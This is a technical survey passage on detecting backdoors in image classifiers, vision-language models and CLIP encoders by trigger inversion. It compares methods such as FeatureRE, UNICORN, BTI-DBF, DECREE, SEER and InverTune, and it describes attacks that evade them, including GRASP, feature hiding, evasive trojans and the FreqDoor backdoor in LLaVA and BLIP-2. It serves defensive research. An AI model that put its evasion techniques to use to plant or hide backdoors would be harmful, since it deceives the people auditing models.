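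An auditor who has only the model and some clean images can't use BEAGLE in this way unless someone else has already caught the same type of attack, so a new type would still get through. BEAGLE's more flexible search can also find changes that fool clean models. To represent warps and filters, it computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of the three-by-three block around the old one, with separate weights at every position, which lets it express almost any small change to an image. On CIFAR-10 models with WaNet backdoors, this raised the average success rate of the recovered triggers from 42% to 94%, but on clean models the rate also rose, from 20% to 80%. The gap was still wide enough for BEAGLE to classify 93% of the models correctly.

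### FeatureRE: a constraint on features

*Neural Cleanse* limits the size of the trigger in the image. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* instead constrains how the trigger affects activations inside the network. Even if a trigger looks different in every image, it has to lead to the same label, so it should activate some neurons in the same way each time. The researchers examined CIFAR-10 classifiers with six kinds of backdoor, including WaNet, SIG and input-aware ones. On most triggered images, the neurons most involved in the backdoor had similar activation values, regardless of what else the image showed. The activations for these images therefore lie close to a hyperplane, a flat region in which some directions are fixed and the rest are free.

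The researchers' method, FeatureRE, cuts the network after its last convolutional layer. Call the first part A, which turns an image into features, and the second part B, which turns features into a label. In place of a mask and a pattern, a small image-to-image network F produces the triggered image F(x). FeatureRE trains F together with a mask m over the features, and for each suspected target label t it minimises

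CE(t, B((1 − m)·a + m·q))

Here a is the features of a clean image, and q is the average of the masked features over the triggered images. The search takes a clean image's features, overwrites a few of them with the values that F produces, and checks whether the network outputs t.

Three limits keep the search from succeeding trivially: F may change the image only slightly, the masked features must have nearly the same values for all triggered images (the hyperplane condition), and the mask may cover only about 5% of the features. FeatureRE flags the model if overwriting the masked features produces the target label more than 80% of the time.

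With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE correctly classified 93% of 40 CIFAR-10 models in the WaNet test and 95% in the input-aware test. K-Arm, which had done very well in the TrojAI competition, got 73% and 55% right. FeatureRE also reached 95% on SIG, with 20 models, and 90% on ISSBA. The ISSBA test had only five backdoored models, of which FeatureRE caught four, so its true detection rate there is very uncertain. The researchers didn't test blended triggers.

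Later tests by other teams were less favourable. In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) fed the images that each method generated into ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models, five times per model, and checked whether the most common prediction was the true target. For FeatureRE, it was the target in 18% of WaNet trials and 22% of input-aware trials, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels. The difference may come from how FeatureRE counts success. It overwrites features inside the network, so it can flag a model correctly without producing an image that activates the backdoor.

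FeatureRE still assumes that backdoor features are separate from ordinary ones. When its designers trained a backdoor to mix the two, FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%. But the mixing also lowered the backdoored model's accuracy on clean images to 87%, compared with 94% for a model with an ordinary backdoor.

### UNICORN: learning the space to search

Four of the five researchers behind FeatureRE went on to develop UNICORN, which returns to the mask and pattern but lets the optimizer choose the space in which to apply them. Wang, Mei and colleagues write a triggered image as

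x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·p)

The function φ converts the image into another representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. For a sticker, φ leaves the image unchanged and the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's. For a filter or a warp, UNICORN assumes that the trigger becomes a small fixed pattern in some other representation. Two neural networks learn φ and φ⁻¹ during the search, so nobody has to specify that representation.

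The search adjusts both networks, the mask and the pattern to make the suspect model give the target label, subject to four constraints. Converting an image to the new representation and back must nearly reproduce the original. The mask may cover only about 10% of the new representation. The triggered image must still resemble the clean one, scoring at least 0.85 on a standard similarity measure where 1 means identical. Finally, the trigger must work regardless of the picture. UNICORN enforces this by combining the features that seem to carry the trigger in one image with the remaining features of another, and requiring the model to still give the target label.

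This last constraint matters most for distinguishing a planted trigger from any change that happens to fool the model. In one set of CIFAR-10 models, triggers recovered with the constraint worked on 94% of images on average, compared with 65% without it.

Across eight attacks, nine architectures and two datasets, UNICORN's recovered triggers averaged a 95.6% attack success rate. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a WaNet backdoor, the recovered trigger worked on 99.95% of images. For three Instagram filters, the rate was between 95% and 98%, compared with 64% to 74% for Neural Cleanse. UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

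Wang, Mei and colleagues also tested detection on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each attack. UNICORN classified 95% of the models correctly for patches, 97.5% for a filter and 92.5% for WaNet. Neural Cleanse did equally well on patches.

They also adapted the search to an image encoder, which outputs a vector and has no labels. They supplied one reference image of the target class and searched for a trigger that moved other images' vectors close to it. In classifiers built on the encoder, the recovered triggers worked on 97% of images, about as often as the planted white square. So inversion can work without a list of labels, but the auditor has to supply a suitable reference image for each suspected target.

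UNICORN's original tests did not include input-aware triggers, which are harder for its formula to handle. The pattern p is the same for every image, so the learned φ has to account for all the variation. Xu, Huang and colleagues found that UNICORN identified the true target in 86% of their WaNet trials but only 18% of their input-aware trials.

### BTI-DBF: starting from the benign features

FeatureRE and UNICORN both assume a target label, search for a trigger, and repeat this for every label. BTI-DBF, by Xu, Huang and colleagues, starts instead from clean images with correct labels, which the auditor already has. It first identifies the features the network needs to classify clean images, then looks for a trigger among the remaining features.

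With A and B as before, the first step finds a mask m over the features that minimises

CE(y, B(m·A(x))) − CE(y, B((1 − m)·A(x)))

where y is the correct label of the clean image x. The network should classify the image correctly from the features that the mask keeps and wrongly from those it removes. The second step trains a generator G, which turns a clean image into a triggered one, by minimising

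‖m·(A(x) − A(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − m)·(A(x) − A(G(x)))‖

while limiting the change to the image. G therefore leaves the benign features alone and changes the others as much as possible. The auditor passes the generated images through the model, and the most common answer is the suspected target.

Neither formula contains a target label, so the search runs once rather than once per label. On CIFAR-10 it took about a minute, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time. BTI-DBF identified the true target in every trial for patches, blended overlays, WaNet and input-aware triggers. When Xu, Huang and colleagues skipped the first step and let G change all the features, the identification rate fell to 24% for WaNet and 22% for input-aware triggers, so most of the result depends on separating the features first.

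All the models in that test were backdoored, so it measures how well BTI-DBF identifies the target when the auditor already knows there is one, and it gives no false-alarm rate. BTI-DBF also had 5% of the training images to work with (2,500 for CIFAR-10), whereas FeatureRE and UNICORN needed only 100. Xu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method, too, relies to some extent on benign and backdoor features being separable.

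Xu, Liu and colleagues found a more basic problem when they used BTI-DBF to flag models. Out of 20 CIFAR-10 models per attack, it caught 19 with input-aware triggers, seven with WaNet triggers, five with patches and none with blended overlays. They traced the failures to the first step, where nothing limits the size of the mask. If the mask m equals 1 everywhere, the network keeps all its features and classifies well, while the removed part is empty and therefore useless for classification. This satisfies the formula without separating any features. On patch and blended models, the mask ended up at 98% to 99% of its maximum size. With a penalty on mask size, the same method caught 18 WaNet models, 18 patch models and all 20 blended ones.

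### The methods side by side

Xu, Liu and colleagues also provide the broadest comparison. The table shows how many of 60 models each method flagged, combining their results for three architectures trained on CIFAR-10. BppAttack, another whole-image trigger, slightly reduces the number of colour levels in the picture.

| Models (60 of each) | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF with penalty |
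|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| Patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 |
| Blended | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 |
| BppAttack | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 |

All three newer methods did much better than Neural Cleanse on triggers that its formula can't express, and worse on simple patches. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that a patch leaves a weaker trace in the features than a warp does, so methods built to find strong traces miss it. An auditor could run Neural Cleanse alongside a newer method, but would then get false alarms from both.

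UNICORN's false alarms are the most serious. It flagged a third of the clean models in this test, compared with one in 20 in its designers' own test, and caught 81% of the backdoored ones. At those rates, in a repository where one model in a hundred has a backdoor, only about one flag in forty would be correct. The figures come from a team with a competing method, which may not have tuned its rivals as carefully as their designers did. But a high false-alarm rate is plausible, since UNICORN learns its own representation and so has the most freedom to find something that works as a trigger on a clean model.

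The competing method, BAN, flagged 55 to 59 of the 60 backdoored models for each attack and no clean models. BAN makes small changes to the network's weights, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images, and combines them with a feature mask like BTI-DBF's. A backdoored network then tends to misclassify images as the target label. BAN can therefore flag a model and suggest its target, but because it doesn't use trigger inversion, it doesn't produce a trigger that an auditor could inspect or test.

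### A frequency-domain trigger for vision-language models

All these methods were built for classifiers, while attackers have begun to use diffuse triggers on models that answer in free text. Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, hide a trigger in an image's frequencies. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. Phase carries most of the visible structure, so FreqDoor leaves it alone and changes only some of the amplitudes, mixing in those of a second picture that the attacker has chosen:

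A′ = (1 − αM)·A + αM·S

In this formula, A holds the amplitudes of the clean image and S those of the attacker's picture. M selects the frequencies to change, and α sets how strongly they are changed. Converting the result back gives an image that looks much like the original, with small changes spread all over it.

Prodhan and colleagues planted the backdoor in three vision-language models, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, by training only the module that connects the vision encoder to the language model. When the trigger is present, the model inserts the attacker's text into an otherwise normal answer. When the models captioned everyday photographs from Flickr8k, the attack succeeded on 98.4% to 99.8% of triggered images. On the more varied COCO photographs, the success rate ranged from 54.5% for LLaVA to 89.3% for BLIP-2.

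Prodhan and colleagues tested the attack against ordinary image processing and three detectors that look for triggered inputs (Spectral Signatures, Beatrix and STRIP). On Flickr8k, JPEG compression cut the success rate to between 53% and 64%, and blurring cut it to 8.5% for LLaVA but only to 76% for InstructBLIP. Spectral Signatures did little better than chance on any of the models. Beatrix separated triggered from clean images almost perfectly on BLIP-2, with an AUROC of 0.99, but reached only 0.58 on LLaVA. They cite Neural Cleanse but didn't run it or any other trigger inversion method, so their results don't show whether an auditor could find the trigger from the model alone.

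In pixels, FreqDoor's change depends on the phases of the clean image, so a fixed mask and pattern can't reproduce it. In amplitudes, however, its formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's, with αM as the mask and S as the pattern. The mask might be compact, because the attack relies mostly on low frequencies. With the trigger restricted to low frequencies, the attack succeeded on 50% to 56% of images, compared with at most 4% for the middle or high ones. An auditor who thought to search the amplitudes would therefore have a suitable space, and UNICORN might in principle learn one. Either search would still need a target to optimize towards, which here is text that only the attacker knows.

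## Attackers who prepare the model for the search

A search can't find diffuse or input-specific triggers if its formula can't express them. An attacker can also keep an ordinary sticker as the trigger and change how the model responds to it. The attacker can reshape the loss surface around the trigger (how the search's loss rises and falls as the input changes), hide the internal features that reveal the backdoor, or disrupt the pattern of labels that the outlier test relies on.

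### Why ordinary backdoors are easy to find

Zhu and colleagues measure how much a trigger can vary and still work, a tolerance they say explains inversion's success. The trigger effective radius is the smallest change to the pixels under the trigger that stops the network from giving the target label, averaged over many triggered images. For simple patches, this radius was much larger than the equivalent figure for the network's ordinary task, so a change large enough to make the network misclassify a clean image often left the backdoor working. They attribute this to the simplicity of most triggers, since a geometric shape is easier to learn than a dog or a truck.

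They measured the radius for ten kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 and ran Neural Cleanse on ten clean and ten backdoored models for each. Differences in radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in AUROC, and backdoors with a large radius were generally easier to detect. Ten attacks is a small sample, and the attacks differ in more than their radius, but there is also a theoretical reason to expect the pattern.

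If the loss is a landscape, the trigger lies at the bottom of a valley and the search is a walk that tends downhill. Zhu and colleagues simplify the walk to two states, inside the valley and outside it, and assume that a walk that enters the valley stays there. The chance of ending in the valley after n steps is then

1 − (1 − w)(1 − p)ⁿ

where w is the chance of starting in the valley and p is the chance of entering it at each step. (The formula printed in their paper is different and can't be right, because it gives negative probabilities after enough steps.) With w at 5% and p at 2%, a search of 100 steps finds the valley 87% of the time. In a valley one-tenth as wide, both chances are ten times smaller and the search succeeds only 19% of the time. A real image has thousands of dimensions, so the numbers are only illustrative. A narrow valley also calls for smaller steps, since a large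 one can jump right over it.

### What Gradient Shaping changes

Ordinary poisoning adds training images that carry the trigger and the attacker's label. Gradient Shaping (GRASP) also adds some images that carry a slightly corrupted trigger and their true label. The network learns to ignore these corrupted triggers, which shrinks the region where the backdoor works and makes the loss around it steeper. Developers often do the reverse, training on noisy copies of an image with an unchanged label to make the network tolerate noise. The attacker only needs to contribute training data, and can apply the technique to most existing triggers.

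Zhu and colleagues combined GRASP with seven attacks and tested four inversion methods on three datasets. One of the four, TABOR, is closely related to Neural Cleanse. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10 for one network architecture, with averages calculated from their results.

| Inversion method | Patch | Patch with GRASP | Average of seven attacks | Average with GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
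| TABOR | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| K-Arm | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Pixel Backdoor | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

AUROC fell in all 84 comparisons on this architecture. Neural Cleanse and TABOR dropped almost to chance, while Pixel Backdoor kept much of its ability to detect patches. A better optimizer therefore seems to recover some of the detection performance that GRASP removes.

The exact values deserve less weight than the direction of the result. The paper describes two clean and two backdoored models for each combination of dataset and architecture, which gives only four pairs to compare. That is too few for such precise figures unless the researchers averaged many runs. Neural Cleanse also performed poorly to begin with, well below its performance on patches in the tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues.

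On models prepared with GRASP, the searches returned the wrong triggers. Their masks overlapped the planted ones by less than 20%. They also worked almost as well on clean models, which suggests that they were natural triggers. Repairs based on them also failed. After Zhu and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model to ignore the trigger that Neural Cleanse had recovered, the planted trigger worked on 11% of images if the backdoor was ordinary and on 87% if the attacker had used GRASP.

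Shrinking the search's steps to one-tenth of the smallest size normally used didn't help, and Neural Cleanse's AUROC stayed around 0.55. Based on the valley model, a defender could also start from many more random points, but each new start makes an already slow search take longer.

An independent study, *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025), found a similar weakness in models that classify text. It changed only how intensively the model trained on the poisoned examples. It tested two methods that search for text triggers, PICCOLO and DBS, and a classifier that examines statistics of the model's weights. Both heavier and lighter training than usual made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector.

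Heavy training removed most of the useful gradient from a large area around the trigger, much as GRASP is meant to do. Light training left the gradient intact but raised the loss at the trigger itself. In one example, that loss was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after ordinary training, so a search that reached the trigger would probably not have flagged it. The attacker didn't need to know which detector the defender would use.

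### Hiding the backdoor's internal features

FeatureRE and BTI-DBF assume that a backdoor uses features that the network's ordinary task doesn't need. An attacker who controls training can blur this distinction. Tan and Shokri (2019) demonstrated this in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, before either method existed. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell from the classifier's hidden features whether an image carried the trigger. At the same time, they trained the classifier to make the discriminator fail while still giving the attacker's label to triggered images. If this works, triggered and clean images produce similar features, with just enough difference for the last layers to tell them apart.

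The experiments used a white square of four by four pixels as the trigger and tested three defences on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Two of the defences look for training images with unusual features, remove them and retrain the network. On one CIFAR-10 architecture, filtering with Spectral Signatures cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor to 1.5%, but the prepared backdoor still worked on 97.3% of triggered images. With a defence that sorts the features into two clusters, the rates were 1.9% for the ordinary backdoor and 96.2% for the prepared one. Across both datasets and two architectures, the prepared backdoors kept success rates of 74% to 97%.

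The other defence was Neural Cleanse's repair method, which removes neurons. On the prepared CIFAR-10 network, removing enough neurons to disable the backdoor cut accuracy to 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. Tan and Shokri gave the defender the true trigger in this test, as if inversion had worked perfectly. Their results therefore show that a defender can have the exact trigger and still be unable to remove the backdoor without severely reducing accuracy. They don't show that the search itself fails.

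Besides poisoning and training, attackers can edit a model's weights directly. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin do this in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* and argue that it gives an attacker more freedom to evade defences.

### Evasive trojans

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 competition about backdoors designed to resist detectors in general. The organisers' own method, "evasive trojans", starts from a clean network and adds the backdoor by further training, with a penalty for differences from clean networks. It also trains the network to behave normally when given an incorrect trigger, which, like GRASP, narrows the range of patterns that activate the backdoor.

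In one track, teams had to plant backdoors in 200 networks that read handwritten digits, and each backdoor had to work on more than 97% of triggered images. The organisers scored each team by the highest AUROC that any of three detectors achieved. This score was 0.94 for standard backdoors and 0.74 for the organisers' evasive ones. The three best teams lowered it to between 0.49 and 0.54.

None of the three detectors used trigger inversion. A flaw in the scoring also rewarded teams for pushing two of them below 0.5, where a defender could have reversed the verdicts. The result against the third detector, MNTD, is harder to dismiss. MNTD trains a classifier on models' answers to a set of queries. The organisers retrained it on each team's submission, but the winning backdoors still reduced it to chance.

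For the final round, the organisers used one of the winning methods to build a new set of digit networks, half of them backdoored. This time the baselines included inversion methods, of which Neural Cleanse reached an AUROC of 0.60 and ABS 0.49. But two new detectors from the competing teams reached 1.00, and a third reached 0.997. At least one of these examined the networks' weights directly instead of searching for a trigger. Preparing a model to defeat one kind of detector may therefore leave it detectable by another, although some cryptographic backdoors provably cannot be found by any efficient search.

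Inversion did better in the competition when experts tuned it. In another track, all the networks had evasive backdoors and the teams had to name the target label. Neural Cleanse was right for 55.7% of the networks, while a team that combined K-Arm and Pixel Backdoor was right for 96.2%. Recovering the trigger was much harder. In a track on locating the planted patch, the best team's masks had an average overlap of 28.4% with the true ones, measured as the area the two masks share divided by the total area they cover. The average for Neural Cleanse was 6.6%.

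As in the TrojAI competitions, the teams could develop their detectors on hundreds of labelled networks made with similar attacks. An ordinary auditor doesn't have such networks.

### Breaking the pattern of labels

Wang and colleagues designed Neural Cleanse for backdoors that send any input to a single label. An attacker who uses a different kind of backdoor can defeat the outlier test, the search or both.

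An attacker can defeat the outlier test by planting backdoors for many labels, as happened with the traffic-sign model. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attack that can plant backdoors in thousands of output classes at once. The search can still work in such a model, so a fixed cut-off like K-Arm's could flag it. A comparison with a clean model trained for the same task could also flag it, if the auditor had one.

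Backdoors whose target label depends on the input disrupt the search more. *Trojan Horse Training for Breaking Defenses against Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning* (Rajabi, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) studies attacks in which a single trigger produces different labels depending on the image's true class. Suppose a trigger makes the model label each of 43 types of traffic sign as the next type on a list. If the types are equally common, the trigger produces any given label on only about 2% of images. A search for a trigger that produces one label across all images would therefore reject the planted trigger even after finding it. A search over pairs of true and target classes could still find it, because the trigger works for 43 of the 1,806 pairs.

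The attacker can also restrict the backdoor to one source class. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, this made Neural Cleanse little better than guessing. It also forces the auditor to search over pairs of source and target classes, which is slower.

Some attacks also hide the trigger behind ordinary features of the source class. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that an imprecise search then tends to recover those features instead of the trigger. The paper proposes a more precise search and reports detection accuracies of 96% to 99% across six combinations of dataset and attack, in tests run by the method's designers.

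### Does a narrow trigger cost the attacker anything?

Defenders can reply that a hard-to-find backdoor should also be hard to use. Angle, lighting and image compression all change how a sticker appears in the input image, so a trigger that works only when reproduced almost exactly should often fail.

Zhu and colleagues accept that the trigger must tolerate at least as much noise as the ordinary task does. Otherwise, the model's owner could add a little noise to every input and disable the backdoor without harming normal performance. They found this requirement easy to meet because ordinary patch triggers tolerate so much noise to begin with.

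They also tested reliability directly by corrupting triggered CIFAR-10 images and comparing an ordinary backdoored network with one prepared using GRASP. The table shows the attack success rates at the mildest and most severe of five corruption levels.

| Corruption | Ordinary, mild | GRASP, mild | Ordinary, severe | GRASP, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 91.2% | 90.0% | 74.6% | 69.2% |
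| Contrast | 70.0% | 76.6% | 6.9% | 13.6% |
| JPEG compression | 71.4% | 69.4% | 39.2% | 42.5% |

GRASP made the backdoor slightly less reliable under changes in brightness and more reliable under changes in contrast. Across all 15 kinds of corruption tested, the two networks mostly performed about equally well. This is evidence against a large loss of reliability, but it comes from one network of each kind and from digital changes to tiny images. A printed sticker photographed from a moving car might work less reliably. An attacker who can upload image files directly avoids most of these problems.

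There is clearer evidence that hiding the internal features makes a model perform worse. FeatureRE's designers built a backdoor to evade their own method, and it also made the model less accurate on clean images, by enough that a buyer might notice. But the competition's evasive backdoors had to work on more than 97% of triggered images, and existing detectors still missed them, so defenders can't currently count on evasion making a backdoor unreliable.

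### What a fair test requires

Few researchers test their defences against attackers of this kind. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and found almost no tests against an attacker who knows the defence. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet. When they retested selected defences on harder datasets and against stealthier, adaptive attacks, performance fell well short of the published claims.

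A fair test gives the attacker full knowledge of the detector and lets them train against the measure it uses to flag a model. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) did this early on by building the measures behind Neural Cleanse and STRIP into the attacker's loss. The attack must also remain useful, so researchers should report the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean inputs alongside the detection rate. Otherwise, a model could pass only because its backdoor has stopped working. To measure false alarms, researchers also need clean models trained in a comparable way and a threshold chosen before the test.

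The defender should be able to respond too. *Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, 2024) models a contest in which the attacker retrains the backdoored model and the detectors recalibrate in reply. The result applies to real audits only if the defender's response relies on resources an auditor would have, and an auditor usually won't have many labelled examples of the new attack.

Who writes the attack also matters. Designers who attack their own defence have little incentive to keep trying after a first attempt fails, and a weak attack can make a weak defence look strong. This caution applies to CLIP-Inspector and AMDET, two detectors for CLIP-type models whose designers ran adaptive tests themselves. A bad result, such as FeatureRE's in its designers' own test, is more informative. Tan and Shokri point to the history of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model nobody has tampered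 with. Adaptive attacks broke many published defences in that field. People who design attacks have the opposite incentive, to run existing detectors without tuning them carefully, which may explain Neural Cleanse's low starting point in the GRASP tests.

The Trojan Detection Challenge came closer to a fair test than most papers, because separate teams worked on the attacks and the detectors, and both had reason to try hard. But its final round used only small digit-reading networks, with patches and blended overlays as triggers.

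## Searching for image triggers in CLIP-type models

CLIP-type models don't come with the list of labels that Neural Cleanse and most of its successors search through, and an attacker can choose any text as the target. DECREE therefore searches for a trigger without specifying a target, SEER searches for the target text and the trigger together, and InverTune estimates the target before searching for the trigger. CLIP-Inspector returns to testing classes one by one, for models already adapted to a known set of classes.

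### What changes when any text can be the target

An auditor could use the vocabulary of CLIP's text encoder as a list of possible targets and run Neural Cleanse on each of its 49,152 words and word pieces. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2024) estimate in *SEER* that this would take about 20 days, since the 1,000 classes of ImageNet alone take more than ten hours. The list would also omit every target longer than one word.

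The auditor could also build an ordinary classifier on top of the image encoder and scan the classifier. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, using an encoder whose backdoor moved triggered images towards a photo of the digit one from a house-number dataset. They built three classifiers on this encoder and scanned each with Neural Cleanse, which flags a classifier when its anomaly index exceeds 2. The index was 2.18 for the house-number classifier, 1.23 for a classifier of everyday objects and 1.49 for a classifier of traffic signs. ABS also flagged only the house-number classifier. The other two classifiers had no label for the attacker's target.

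The backdoor can also be outside the encoders. Many users adapt CLIP to their own classes by prompt tuning, which trains only a small add-on and leaves both encoders unchanged. In a common version called CoCoOp, the add-on is a two-layer network, the meta-net, which takes the image's embedding and produces vectors that replace the words "a photo of a" in front of each class name. If a company pays an outside provider to do this training, the provider can plant a backdoor in the meta-net, and an audit of the encoders alone would miss it.

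All four methods need the model's weights and gradients. Defenders often lack both because CLIP is typically a frozen component inside a larger system, according to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026).

### Two attacks called BadCLIP

Two teams independently named different attacks BadCLIP. Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *BadCLIP*, attack the meta-net. Their trigger is a noise pattern that is the same for every image and changes each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255. They train the pattern and the meta-net together on 16 images per class, until the model labels clean images correctly and gives the attacker's class to images with the pattern.

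The trigger slightly changes the image's embedding, which makes the meta-net output different vectors, and these change the embeddings of the class names. Bai and colleagues tested how much the change to the class names matters by replacing the meta-net's output with fixed vectors, so that the trigger could affect only the image side. Averaged over 11 datasets, the attack then worked on 95.3% of images from the training classes but only 2.2% of images from new classes, compared with 99.5% and 99.0% with the meta-net. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean images from the training classes was 79.6%, compared with 80.5% for CoCoOp without the backdoor. Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored model a low anomaly index, similar to that of a clean model.

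The other BadCLIP, by Liang and colleagues (2024), changes the image encoder. According to *InverTune*, the attacker optimizes a patch for a chosen target text, adds it to a small share of captioned images, and gives them captions about the target. Fine-tuning on this data moves the embeddings of patched images towards those of the target text and real pictures of the target. In InverTune's tests, the attacker poisoned 0.3% of half a million images, and the patch then made CLIP label 98.36% of images as mushrooms.

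The two attacks plant different kinds of trigger for an auditor to find. Liang's is a patch that acts through the encoder, while Bai's is noise across the whole image that acts mainly through an add-on. InverTune's best-known result is on Liang's attack, and CLIP-Inspector's is on Bai's.

### Searching without a target

DECREE, developed by Feng and colleagues, relies on a universal trigger moving very different pictures to the same place in the embedding space. They measured this on 1,024 small photographs. In a backdoored encoder, the average cosine similarity between two pictures was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29.

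The search uses a mask m and a pattern, like Neural Cleanse, but its goal contains no label:

minimise ‖m‖₁, subject to average cos(E(x′), E(y′)) > 0.99

Here E is the image encoder, and x′ and y′ are two different images with the same candidate trigger stamped on them. DECREE searches for the smallest trigger that makes the embeddings of all the images nearly identical. It needs only one search per encoder, which took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders. Because this search produces a single mask, DECREE can't compare it with others, so it flags the encoder if the mask's norm is below a fixed threshold of 10% of the largest possible value.

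DECREE detected 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two of 111 clean ones. Among the CLIP encoders, it detected all 36 with an image target and 33 of 36 with a text target, and it flagged none of the 24 clean ones. The three it missed all had target texts built around the word "one". Feng and colleagues suggest that text targets are harder to detect because the attacker uses many captions containing the same word, so the embeddings of triggered images cluster less tightly. The trigger in the CLIP tests was always a white square in the lower right corner, covering about 1% of the image, which is close to the easiest case for a mask-based search.

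The DECREE paper also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the encoder to keep the embeddings of triggered images apart. With a mild version of this training, the backdoor worked on 93.6% of images and DECREE still detected it, with a mask at 8.4% of the maximum size. With a stronger version, the mask grew to 14.0% and the backdoor escaped detection, but it worked on only 69.9% of images. The detection threshold lies between these two mask sizes, so an attacker who tuned the training carefully might escape with a success rate well above 70%. The test used small encoders trained on CIFAR-10, not CLIP.

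DECREE failed to detect CTRL, an attack whose trigger is spread over the whole image. This gap matters in practice because diffuse triggers can work on CLIP. *InverTune* reported a CLIP backdoor using WaNet, which warps the image, that worked on 96% of images. Feng and colleagues had earlier had some reason to consider diffuse triggers a minor threat to encoders, because when they tried to plant WaNet's warp in one, it worked on only 10% of images, which is chance for ten classes. DECREE also can't detect Bai's attack, which leaves the encoder clean, and it doesn't identify the target.

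### Searching for the text and the trigger together

SEER adds the target to the search. It can do this because an optimizer can adjust a text's embedding in small steps, though not its words. SEER minimises

(1 − S) + λ₁‖m‖₁ + λ₂‖F − F₀‖₂

where F is the embedding of the unknown target text and S is the average cosine similarity between F and the embeddings of the stamped images. The second term keeps the trigger small. F₀ is the average embedding of all 49,152 entries in CLIP's vocabulary. The search starts there, and the third term stops F from drifting too far away, into regions where no real text lies.

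SEER is closely related to DECREE. If F could move freely, its best position would be the average direction of the stamped images' embeddings, and S would then measure how tightly those embeddings cluster. Keeping F near real text allows SEER to identify a target. During the search, SEER ranks the vocabulary by similarity to F. In one model with the target "airplane", the word "airplanes" rose from rank 34,662 to first after one iteration, and related words filled much of the top 20. In the clean version of the model, the top words had little in common and kept changing.

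SEER flags a model if −log(1 − S) is above 3, which means S is above 0.95. Zhu, Ning and colleagues tested it on 50 clean CLIP models and 50 backdoored with fixed patches, patches in random positions, a blended overlay, or BadEncoder, an earlier attack that fine-tunes the image encoder. SEER caught 46 of the backdoored models (92%) and flagged none of the clean ones. It found the target word or a close variant in 45. The search took less than ten minutes for a medium-sized CLIP model.

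SEER recovers only part of longer target texts, such as "table" for "on a table" and "stop" for "stop sign". This would usually be enough for an auditor to know what to investigate. When a model had eight backdoors with different targets, SEER flagged the model and found one of the backdoors.

SEER's record of no false alarms is probably too favourable. Zhu, Ning and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 after seeing that it separated clean from backdoored models in most of the same 100 cases, and the margin was sometimes small. In one architecture, the clean models averaged 2.63, while a model backdoored with a 16-by-16-pixel patch scored 3.41. A different clean model could easily score above 3. Also, none of the four attacks was designed to evade SEER.

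### Guessing the target first

InverTune starts with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that makes a model misclassify almost any image it is added to. Clean models have such perturbations too, but in a backdoored model the easiest wrong answer to produce for every image is usually the attacker's target. A search for any misclassification therefore tends to find a perturbation that produces that target.

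InverTune optimizes the perturbation to raise each image's similarity to the closest wrong text and lower its similarity to the right one. It then adds the perturbation to 50,000 images and counts how many the model assigns to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes before and after. The class whose share rises most is the suspected target. The table shows the results for six attacks on CLIP, all with "mushroom" as the true target (an agaric is a kind of mushroom).

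| Attack | Rise for "mushroom" (percentage points) | Next-largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 39.9 | 23.3 (echidna) |
| Blended | 61.1 | 4.8 (doormat) |
| SIG | 37.4 | 17.6 (agaric) |
| WaNet | 26.4 | 26.0 (agaric) |
| BadEncoder | 4.2 | 0.6 (pillow) |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 97.2 | 2.1 (agaric) |

InverTune identified the right target in all six cases, though its margin for WaNet was only 0.39 points. It also identified the right target in three models fine-tuned to be more accurate, and in a model with two backdoors it ranked the two targets first and second. It failed when the attacker had poisoned only 0.01% of the training images, but that backdoor worked on just 1.3% of images. These results are good, but they cover few models, most with the same target.

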